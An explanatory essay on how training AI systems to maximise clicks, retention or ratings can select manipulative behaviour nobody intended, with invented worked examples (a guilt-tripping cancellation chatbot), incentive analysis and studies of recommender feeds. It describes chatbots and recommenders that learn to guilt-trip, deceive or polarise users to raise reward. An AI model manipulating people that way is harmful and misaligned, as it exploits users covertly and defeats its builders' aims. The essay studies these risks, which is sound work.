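# Builder intent and manipulation discovered by optimisation in AI systems

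## Three places where intent could lie: the builder, the optimiser and the trained system

To manipulate someone is to influence them by means other than giving good reasons, without their recognising what is being done. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation also requires an intention to manipulate, and AI systems have made this a practical question. A company that trains an AI system chooses a measure, such as clicks or customer ratings, and has a computer search for whatever raises it. The search can produce behaviour that manipulates people even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

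The simplest example involves hardly any AI. In an A/B test, a business randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, then counts which version gets more clicks or sales. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer who coined several of the standard names for deceptive web designs, describes an automated kind in deceptive.design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, a chapter of his 2023 book. Facebook and Google let an advertiser load a batch of ad variants and leave the test to run by itself. The tool drops the ads that few people click and shows the winner to everyone. Brignull then imagines a less limited system that writes its own copy, publishes its own pages and tests endless variations of them. He thinks deceptive designs are inevitable unless somebody builds in ethical or legal limits, because they are common, easy to make and generally get more clicks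 than honest ones.

In the tools Brignull reports on, a person still supplies every variant. In a Cardiff University blog post, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk gives an example involving a whole website. A designer wants a site that is "good" in some loose sense, lets an automated test make the choice, and ends up with a page that exploits its visitors, although nobody designed it to deceive them.

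Brignull argues in deceptive.design's *The rise of deceptive patterns* that the exploitative page would win the test because it gets two chances at each visitor. Take a page with some persuasive text and a checkbox that is already ticked. Visitors whom the text persuades leave the box ticked. Some of the others never notice the box, and the test counts them as conversions too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text persuades 10% of visitors and a fifth of the rest overlook the box. The page with an empty box converts at most 10% of visitors, while the page with the ticked box converts 28%. The ticked box therefore wins unless enough people spot the trick and leave in disgust, and the test doesn't measure whether the trick was good for anyone.

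The intent to deceive the visitor could belong to the builder, the optimiser or the trained system. The builder is the people or company who choose the objective, the data and the training method; here, it is whoever decided that the test should count sign-ups. The optimiser is the search procedure that changes a system to raise its score; here, it is the routine that tallies sign-ups and discards the losing page. The trained system is what the optimiser produces. Here it is only a web page, but it could be a recommender or a chatbot, and a chatbot may or may not pursue an outcome of its own.

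The optimiser is the easiest of the three to rule out. It compares scores and keeps the higher one. It makes the same comparison whether a page wins through cheaper shipping or a hidden checkbox, and nothing in the procedure represents what the visitor believes. Brignull put a Venus flytrap, a plant whose scent mimics fruit and flowers, on the cover of his book as an emblem of unscrupulous companies. It suits the optimiser better, because natural selection produced a very good lure without any intent to deceive.

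### What training does

A chatbot responds to what its users say, whereas a web page stays fixed once the test ends. A few terms help explain how a contest over clicks can produce a chatbot.

The objective is the measured quantity that training raises. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward. The optimiser then adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which the system picks an action or reply in each situation, so that high-reward actions become more likely. In a language model, the policy gives the probability of each possible next word, given the conversation so far. The builder writes the reward but doesn't write the policy by hand, because the optimiser finds it by searching for one that scores well.

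Meta has carried out the step from ad testing to a trained writer of ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a language model that suggests new wordings to advertisers. Meta first trained it to imitate a set of curated ads. The team then went through old campaigns in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same image and the same audience, and marked the text with the higher click rate as the better of each pair. From those pairs they trained a reward model, a second system that gives any ad text a score. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards texts that maximise

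score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length),

where β and α set how heavily each penalty counts. The drift penalty is a standard brake that keeps the model's output close to what it wrote before. The length penalty has a more interesting history: the team added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Nobody at Meta had asked for long ads. It is a harmless case of a trait that the builder did not choose and had to notice before correcting.

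In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers, the click-trained model achieved a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for a version trained only to imitate, a relative gain of 6.7%. The result shows that training on clicks increases clicks, but Jiang and colleagues did not examine whether the increase came from clearer writing or from something worse, such as manipulation. Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran. Clicks were themselves a substitute for purchases, which advertisers want but which are too rare to give a clean signal.

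Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts people's judgements where Meta put clicks. Human raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, a reward model turns those choices into scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable and the other kind less so. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the gap between two scores matters:

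probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The formula gives a 50% chance that the rater prefers answer A if both answers have equal scores, and about 88% if A leads by two points. It has no term for why the rater preferred A, so an answer chosen for being correct can earn the same score as one chosen for sounding confident.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which training can over-optimise. He also points out that RLHF is now only one stage in making a chatbot. Developers first train the model on example answers, and alongside RLHF they use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. When a program checks arithmetic, there is no human rater to flatter, so manipulation is mostly a concern in training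 that depends on people's approval or behaviour.

### Four combinations

With the optimiser ruled out, the remaining questions are whether the builder intends the manipulation and whether the trained system does. A subscription business that wants fewer cancellations can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

| | The trained system intends it | The trained system does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder intends it** | The company tells a chatbot to make departing customers feel guilty, and the chatbot picks its words to that end. | The company enters a page with a hard-to-find "cancel" link in an A/B test, hoping that it wins. |
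| **The builder does not** | The company rewards a chatbot for customers kept, expecting better service. The chatbot plans its replies around guilt because guilt keeps people. | The company tests hundreds of machine-made layouts for customers kept. One with a hard-to-find "cancel" link wins and goes live. |

Real cases fit the boxes less neatly, even when a builder admits intent. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, recalls Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, saying that its makers knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". This seems to belong in the top row, but Klenk notes that the link between such an attitude at the head of a company and the influence on any one user is tenuous, with a great deal of software in between.

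Deceptive designs can also appear without any competition for clicks. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to write 1,080 components for online shops, such as carts, search panels and sign-up forms. Designers checked each one by hand and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The figure was still 52.5% when the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests. All 72 banners advertising current deals contained at least one. Brignull had predicted something similar, reasoning that models trained on today's websites would reproduce their tricks, and imitation is the most likely explanation here too. The study used a broad definition of deceptive design, which included a bright red button meant to hurry the shopper and a missing privacy notice, but a stricter definition would be unlikely to bring the figure near zero.

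The same experiment shows that a builder can get more deceptive designs without asking for deception. When Chen and colleagues added business goals to the instructions, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned carts, the share with deceptive designs rose by 15.8 percentage points over the neutral instructions. Telling the models to serve the user lowered the share by only 5.8 points. These results may not belong in the bottom right-hand box, where nobody intends anything, because the models also explained their designs, sometimes writing that red would create urgency and boost sales. It is hard to tell whether such an explanation gives the cause of a choice or merely sounds like a designer talking.

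The most useful evidence for the left-hand column comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. In one condition, the model had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had only the covert goal and was told not to deceive or invent facts. A language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under the explicit instructions and in 8.8% under the goal alone.

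The 8.8% is interesting because the researchers, who are the builders here, asked the chatbot to change people's minds without asking it to use fear or guilt, and it used some of both. A builder can evidently intend an end without intending the means, a distinction missing from the table's yes-or-no answers. The experiment still doesn't belong in the bottom left-hand box, because the goal came from the researchers' instructions rather than from training, and we can't tell from a count of techniques whether the model chose them because they would work. The techniques may not have added much. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot moved people more than static information cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions.

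### Four axes

Asking only whether there was intent leaves out much of what people care about when they call something manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger (2023), sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Much of the later discussion can use this fuller description.

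A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its reward in training. For example, a recommender has an incentive to make its users more predictable if predictable users are easier to keep watching. The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have too little data or training to find it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, which builders can change.

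In this usage, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The purpose of including intent is to separate a reliable pattern from an accident. During training, a system often tries actions at random, and it may once take an action that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. A definition without intent would call that single accident manipulation, which seems premature. A definition with intent needs a way to detect it, and researchers have proposed several formal tests without agreeing on one.

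Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person sees the influence and goes along with it, and from coercion, where they see it but do not assent. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them nudges them towards "yes", and because it is unclear what they would have to be unaware of: how the system chooses, how the company trained it, or that there is a system at all.

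Harm has to be measured against a baseline. If any change from how a person was before counts as harm, a news recommender harms its readers whenever it informs them. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but deciding what "without the system" means involves a value judgement. Dropping harm from the definition altogether would wrongly include useful systems. For example, the purpose of a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more is to change what they believe.

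Whether Klenk's website manipulates its visitors depends on which axes a definition includes. The page's trick raised the score, so there was an incentive. Visitors did not notice the trick, and it probably left them worse off. Only intent is missing, because neither the designer nor the page had any. The site therefore manipulates every visitor who misses the box, unless the definition requires intent, in which case it manipulates nobody.

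When Carroll and colleagues speak of a system's intent, they claim nothing about whether it has a mind or moral standing. They are also "emphatically" not absolving designers, who remain responsible for making systems safe even as those systems become harder to predict. This warning is needed because a company could use the bottom left-hand box of the table as an excuse, saying that its chatbot came up with the guilt-tripping on its own. Perhaps it did, but the company still chose to reward the chatbot for each customer it kept.

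## How maximising a score selects manipulation nobody asked for

A company that rewards its chatbot for each customer who stays has specified a goal but not how the chatbot should reach it. The chatbot earns the same reward whether a customer stays because it fixed a billing error or because it made her feel that leaving would let the staff down.

Training repeats a short cycle. The chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it answers the same request to cancel differently each time. Most replies process the request or offer a cheaper plan, and a few mention how sad the team will be. Each conversation then scores, say, 1 if the customer stays and 0 if she leaves. The optimiser makes the above-average replies more probable, and the next round begins from the adjusted model. If replies that use guilt turn up occasionally and score above average, training makes them more common, even if nobody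 thought of guilt as a tactic. Random variation can produce such replies even in a chatbot with safety training, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

### A chatbot that answers cancellations

Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose that honest replies keep 30 customers in 100 and guilt-inducing replies keep 45, and that 1% of the chatbot's replies induce guilt before reward training begins. The company trains the chatbot to maximise

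average reward − b × (drift from the starting model),

where b is the strength of the penalty. This is the score Meta used for its ads, without the penalty on length.

The best possible policy under this score has a simple form. Write p for a reply's probability after training, p₀ for its probability before, and r for its average reward. The drift is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the trained chatbot's replies, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding a sliver of probability to one reply changes the score by

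r − b × ln(p/p₀) − b

per unit added. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the sliver has to come from some other reply. At the optimum no such transfer can raise the score, which means that this quantity must be equal for every reply. Setting it to a constant and rearranging gives ln p = ln p₀ + r/b + another constant, or

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation more formally. The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). It also holds when rewards are noisy, as in the problem of choosing among a few actions, which *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026)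 analyses. Each customer either stays or leaves, but the formula uses only the average for each kind of reply.

With two kinds of reply, honest and guilt-inducing, the odds of a guilt-inducing reply start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.15/b), because guilt-inducing replies earn 0.15 more reward on average.

| Penalty b | Odds of guilt multiplied by | Guilt-inducing replies | Customers kept per 100 |
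|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% | 30.2 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 30.4 |
| 0.03 | 148 | 60% | 39.0 |
| 0.015 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 44.9 |

A company that watches only the last column will see steady improvement and prefer the weakest penalty.

The formula contains only the starting probabilities, the reward and the penalty, not the builder's wishes. Suppose one company hopes its chatbot will guilt-trip people and another would be horrified to learn that its chatbot does. If both start from the same model and use the same reward with b = 0.03, both end up with 60%. Their wishes can make a difference only if they change what the companies reward, how hard they train or which model they start from, or if somebody reads the conversations and steps in.

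*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers include the drift penalty to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to prevent a collapse into a single high-scoring answer. The penalty isn't designed to prevent manipulation, and it would restrain an honest improvement as strongly as a shift of the same size towards using guilt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as merely opposing the pull of the reward, so developers must tune it carefully. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without any penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring reply, or on several if they tie.

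The advantage doesn't have to be large. If guilt kept 31 customers in 100 instead of 45, its share would still reach 99.6% at b = 0.001. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model if the penalty is weak enough.

A reply that the starting model could never produce stays impossible, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model ordinarily gives every permitted reply some positive probability. Even if only one reply in a million induced guilt at the start, guilt-inducing replies would make up 77% of replies at the optimum when b = 0.01.

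The optimiser can reinforce a guilt-inducing reply only if the model produces one during training. If the model initially does so in 1% of conversations, a run of 500 conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in a million, the same run would almost certainly include none, but a service that trains on millions of real conversations would probably include at least one.

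Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the starting model. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, one trained model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across six such pairs of models, questions that the starting model had never solved made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. Reinforcement learning had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Mathematics problems alone can't show whether the same holds for influencing people, but if it does, reinforcement learning will mostly amplify tactics that the model already had.

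Real training also stops short of the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit drift penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as showing the direction in which training pushes. A different algorithm might not change that direction. Rafailov and colleagues' method, for example, fits the model directly to people's choices between answers, without reinforcement learning, but aims at the same optimum.

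### Goodhart's law

The company presumably wanted satisfied customers, but measured how many customers it kept because that was easier to count. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about such substitutes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) expect that raising the substitute measure will at first improve what the builder cares about, but that past some critical point, further training will make it worse.

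The cancellation chatbot follows this course once it has something useful to offer. Add a third kind of reply, which fixes whatever made the customer want to leave, and count how many customers both stay and are still satisfied a month later. The numbers are again invented:

- Plain honest replies make up 79% of the total at the start. They keep 30 customers in 100, of whom 28 are satisfied.
- Replies that fix the problem make up 20%. They keep 40, of whom 38 are satisfied.
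- Guilt-inducing replies make up 1%. They keep 45, of whom 15 are satisfied.

The same formula then gives these results:

| Penalty b | Guilt-inducing replies | Kept per 100 | Kept and satisfied per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 32 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 2% | 34 | 31 |
| 0.03 | 19% | 40 | 33 |
| 0.015 | 58% | 43 | 25 |

Down to b = 0.03, the reward does roughly what the company hoped. The chatbot fixes more problems and more customers are satisfied, so a company that checked on its customers early in training would have seen an improvement, although the chatbot is already using guilt more often. At b = 0.015, few plain replies are left to replace, so further gains come from replacing repairs with guilt, which keeps five more customers in 100. Satisfaction drops below its starting level while the measured score reaches its best value so far.

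Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program moves from one corner to another. They gave each world a true reward, mixed it with varying amounts of a second, randomly chosen reward to make a flawed substitute, and trained programs on the substitute with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots go wrong, since nobody chooses a business measure at random, but the experiments show that the pattern can occur without people or language. They also show that many imperfect measures do no such damage. Choosing a better measure helps, but Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that no non-trivial substitute is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation.

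### Incentives as paths through a person

A builder rarely knows beforehand how well each tactic will work. A causal influence diagram allows some of the analysis without those numbers. It is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with one point for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for whatever lies between or around them. For the cancellation chatbot it would include these arrows:

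- reply → customer's guilt → customer stays (reward)
- reply → what the customer knows about her options → customer stays (reward)
- reply → customer's mood for the rest of the evening

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has on a variable if it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. The test is a thought experiment about the best-scoring policy, which in the two-reply version with no drift penalty is to induce guilt every time. In the thought experiment, the reply stays the same, but the customer feels only as much guilt as an honest reply would have caused. If this changes her chance of staying, the system has an instrumental control incentive on guilt. If guilt is the only reason these replies work, the number of customers kept would fall from 45 in 100 to 30.

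Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive of this kind exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. An earlier definition required only that controlling the variable be useful. Carey, Langlois and colleagues object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

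No arrow leads from the customer's evening mood to the reward, so the chatbot has no incentive to affect her mood. The guilt may still spoil her evening. An analysis of incentives covers what a system could use to increase its reward, but some of the harm the system does will be a side effect that doesn't increase the reward.

The same test explains why a recommender can have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Emotional users, for instance, may be easier to predict. In Everitt and colleagues' example, the posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the incentive can exist even though the designers don't want the system to polarise anyone.

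Recommenders may already have followed a similar path. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which would make sense if systems trained on engagement had learned to promote them. But they acknowledge that such material may also spread partly because of factors such as what people want to read and what others supply, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

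In these diagrams, a path through a person shows an incentive to influence her, but not necessarily to manipulate her, since an honest reply also works through the customer's mind by telling her something she didn't know. The arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them must already know what causes what. Carroll and colleagues add that the boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences may be too blurred to draw them as separate points. Even so, a builder who diagrams the cancellation chatbot before training it, and thinks to include the customer's guilt, will notice that guilt lies on a path to the reward.

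### Imitation

Imitation is the obvious source of the 1% of replies that induce guilt. Before any reward training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, including guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues call this the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. Novels contain plenty of manipulation, and it is often too subtle for a filter to catch.

Removing every example would also cause problems. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a chatbot should be able to recognise guilt-tripping without doing it, because one trained without any examples would be little help to someone being guilt-tripped.

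A model trained to imitate text can learn to produce manipulative language without any customer reacting to it. During this stage, the score depends on how well the model predicts words already on the page. Predicting a guilt trip where the text contains one improves the score, so in a loose sense the model has an incentive to produce the words, but it has no incentive to change what anybody feels or does. This is why Carroll and colleagues warn against judging a system by its objective alone, without looking at the data.

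The cancellation chatbot shows that a system can manipulate people without being rewarded for it, and can rarely manipulate them even when it would be rewarded. The chatbot guilt-tripped 1% of customers before the company rewarded it for keeping them. Guilt-tripping has the same advantage in reward at b = 0.15 as at b = 0.015, yet more than 97% of replies remain honest under the stronger penalty. Researchers therefore distinguish between an incentive that is merely present, one that training reveals, and one that the system pursues. A builder who wants to remove the behaviour needs different fixes for its two sources, the training text and the reward. Removing the reward for keeping customers would leave the original 1%. Cleaning up the training text would leave less guilt-tripping for the reward to amplify, but the incentive would remain.

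## How the choice of learning procedure exposes hidden incentives

A news recommender that is scored on predicting clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its readers or by changing them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used small simulations to show that the training method can determine which of these happens, even when the system is scored in the same way. A builder who switches methods only to get better predictions could therefore end up with a system that changes people.

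Krueger and colleagues describe three stages for an incentive:

- An incentive is present when a behaviour would improve the score, as driving away hard-to-predict readers would for a recommender.
- The incentive is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour at a rate above chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. A recommender that learns only from whether its last prediction was right has no means of connecting its choices with who visits next month.
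- The learner pursues the incentive when it actually performs the behaviour, which it may not do if something else pays better.

Developers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, they keep test questions out of the training data because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the answers. Training a recommender on a fixed log of old clicks also hides the incentive to change readers, because nothing the recommender does can alter the log. A builder who doesn't realise this may switch to a training method that exposes the incentive.

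### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of a single property. In the second, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but its opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

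Defecting earns the learner half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one. But cooperating raises its payoff in the next round by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

The names are misleading, because cooperation is the behaviour the builder doesn't want. It corresponds to showing a reader something that will make her easier to please tomorrow, even though she probably won't click it today. The researchers set the learner to count only the current step's reward, so it should always defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

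They then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, it compares their latest rewards, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is still trained only on its reward from the present step, and the payoffs are unchanged. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated.

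Some arithmetic explains why. A learner that steadily cooperates with probability p will also have cooperated last round with probability p, so its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Training within each learner reduces its probability of cooperating, because each act of cooperation immediately lowers its score by half a point, but copying between learners raises that probability, because the most cooperative learners tend to have the best scores when the procedure compares them. Copying had more effect when it happened more often and when the population was larger, since a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

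Cooperation arose partly because the outer loop looks further ahead than the learners do, but it also appeared when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure was also exploiting a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and is collecting the reward for it.

The researchers found the same problem in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, with no outer loop and only the present reward counted. Their Q-learner explored at random a tenth of the time and otherwise repeated whichever action looked better. Most of its experience therefore came from cooperating after it had cooperated, which earned 0, and defecting after it had defected, which earned −1/2. This made cooperation look better than it was, and in 10 of 30 runs the Q-learner went on cooperating most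 of the time. It did so only when the researchers gave it a favourable start, and otherwise always defected. Still, setting a learner to ignore future reward evidently doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

The first unit test involves only predictions. A learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict. Ordinary training passed this test as well, but population-based training with large populations often produced learners that guessed badly on the second number and benefited later. A system that only makes predictions can therefore have an incentive to change what it predicts.

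### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts what she will click, and the site uses that prediction to choose the top article. Seeing a topic at the top makes readers of her type more interested in it. How much they like the top article affects how often they come back.

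The team trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without the outer loop, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials. The outer loop copied the recommenders with the most accurate predictions. With copying, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

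Recommenders might change readers more simply because they are more accurate, so they should be compared at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with copying caused larger shifts than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, but smaller shifts below that level. Apparently only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive, so a weak prototype that doesn't change its readers is poor evidence that a stronger successor won't.

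The simulation shows that, where a recommender can change people, a new training method can increase how much it does so without any change to the objective. It can't show whether news sites change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues wrote that change into it. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". Its results also held only when the mix of readers could change faster than the readers' interests. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, a remedy that worked in both unit tests, did not work in this simulation.

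### A company as the outer loop

Carroll and colleagues point out that people at companies also select between versions of a recommender, by retraining it, adjusting its settings and keeping what performs well. This cycle might favour long-term manipulation that increases profit, even if every version learns only from short-term measures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains two versions of a feed to predict the next click. The first gets 10 clicks per visit from users who visit 10 times a month. The second gets 9 clicks per visit, but it happens to show more quarrels, and its users come back 12 times a month to see the replies. The second version therefore gets 108 clicks per user each month, compared with 100 for the first, although neither was trained on return visits. The company keeps the second version and trains the next generation from it, even if no engineer knows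 about the quarrels.

Real platforms optimise their feeds at two levels. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter ranked posts using models trained to predict ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. It also notes that platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best retain users.

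This outer loop is probably weaker than the one in the simulations. A company can't compare a thousand versions every few steps, and its tests have to last long enough for changes in users to affect the results. Its staff can also ask why a version won, a check that population-based training doesn't include. But if the numbers look good, they may not ask, and the cycle can go on for years. Carroll and colleagues present the danger as a possibility, not something they have observed.

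A company can also reveal the incentive directly by training a recommender to count future clicks. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2023 that platforms including YouTube and Meta seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning on long-term measures. One of the original reasons for doing so was to reduce clickbait, which does well when only the next click counts. Counting later clicks too removes some of this advantage, but gives the system more opportunity to change people gradually.

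Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned a point for each click. Based on research on polarisation, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

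The trained recommender learned what left-wing users liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then showed them mostly left-wing posts until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't do this to the centrist user, who couldn't be polarised in the simulation.

The recommender can gain more clicks than it loses by showing the "strong left" user right-wing posts. She starts out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing her seven or eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those posts raise her left-wing click rate to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the last fifteen posts will bring in about five extra clicks.

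Kasirzadeh and Evans tried a much cruder policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. They take this to mean that the learning method tends to arrive at the unsafe policy even when safer alternatives earn about as much reward. The comparison is imperfect because random recommendations will also polarise some users by accident. As with the news site, the researchers built the polarisation in, so the simulation shows only that a standard method can find and use such an effect where one exists.

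### Evidence from real feeds

Amplification means showing people more of some material than they would otherwise have seen. To establish that a feed has learned to manipulate its users in the way these simulations describe, a study would also need to show that the feed changes its users, that the changed users engage more, and that the feed would rank posts differently if its users couldn't be changed.

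There is good evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified anger and political hostility. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in 806 users' ranked feeds with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Users said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about that side. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but liked the political ones less than the political tweets among the latest ten.

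Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed in this audit to leave people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms select their algorithms for retention. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. Perhaps strong feeling of any kind keeps people on a platform, but an audit at a single point in time can't establish that or whether the effects last.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American X users. They attribute the mismatch between the feed and its users' stated values to tensions within engagement. If they are right, a feed can serve people badly just by following their clicks, without learning to change them.

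The best evidence that a feed changes its users comes from a 2023 experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

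Switching the ranking off did not produce the opposite shift. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people start following accounts that the ranked feed shows them, especially those of conservative activists, and keep following them after the ranking is switched off. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study didn't measure. But if the explanation is right, X's feed changes the people whose behaviour it later predicts, as the simulated news site did. The experiment did not test whether the changed users were more profitable, or whether that was why the feed promoted activists.

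Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports on people who chose up to five YouTube videos in one sitting from either slanted or balanced recommendations. One sitting is too short to rule out a gradual change, the kind a long-horizon recommender would exploit.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension either applied one of five alternative rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people or left the feeds unchanged. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the ordinary feeds held people's attention by polarising them, people should spend less time on a less polarising feed.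 Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The alternative feeds also differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, so this is only an indirect test, but it gives little support to the idea that polarisation was bringing the platforms much attention.

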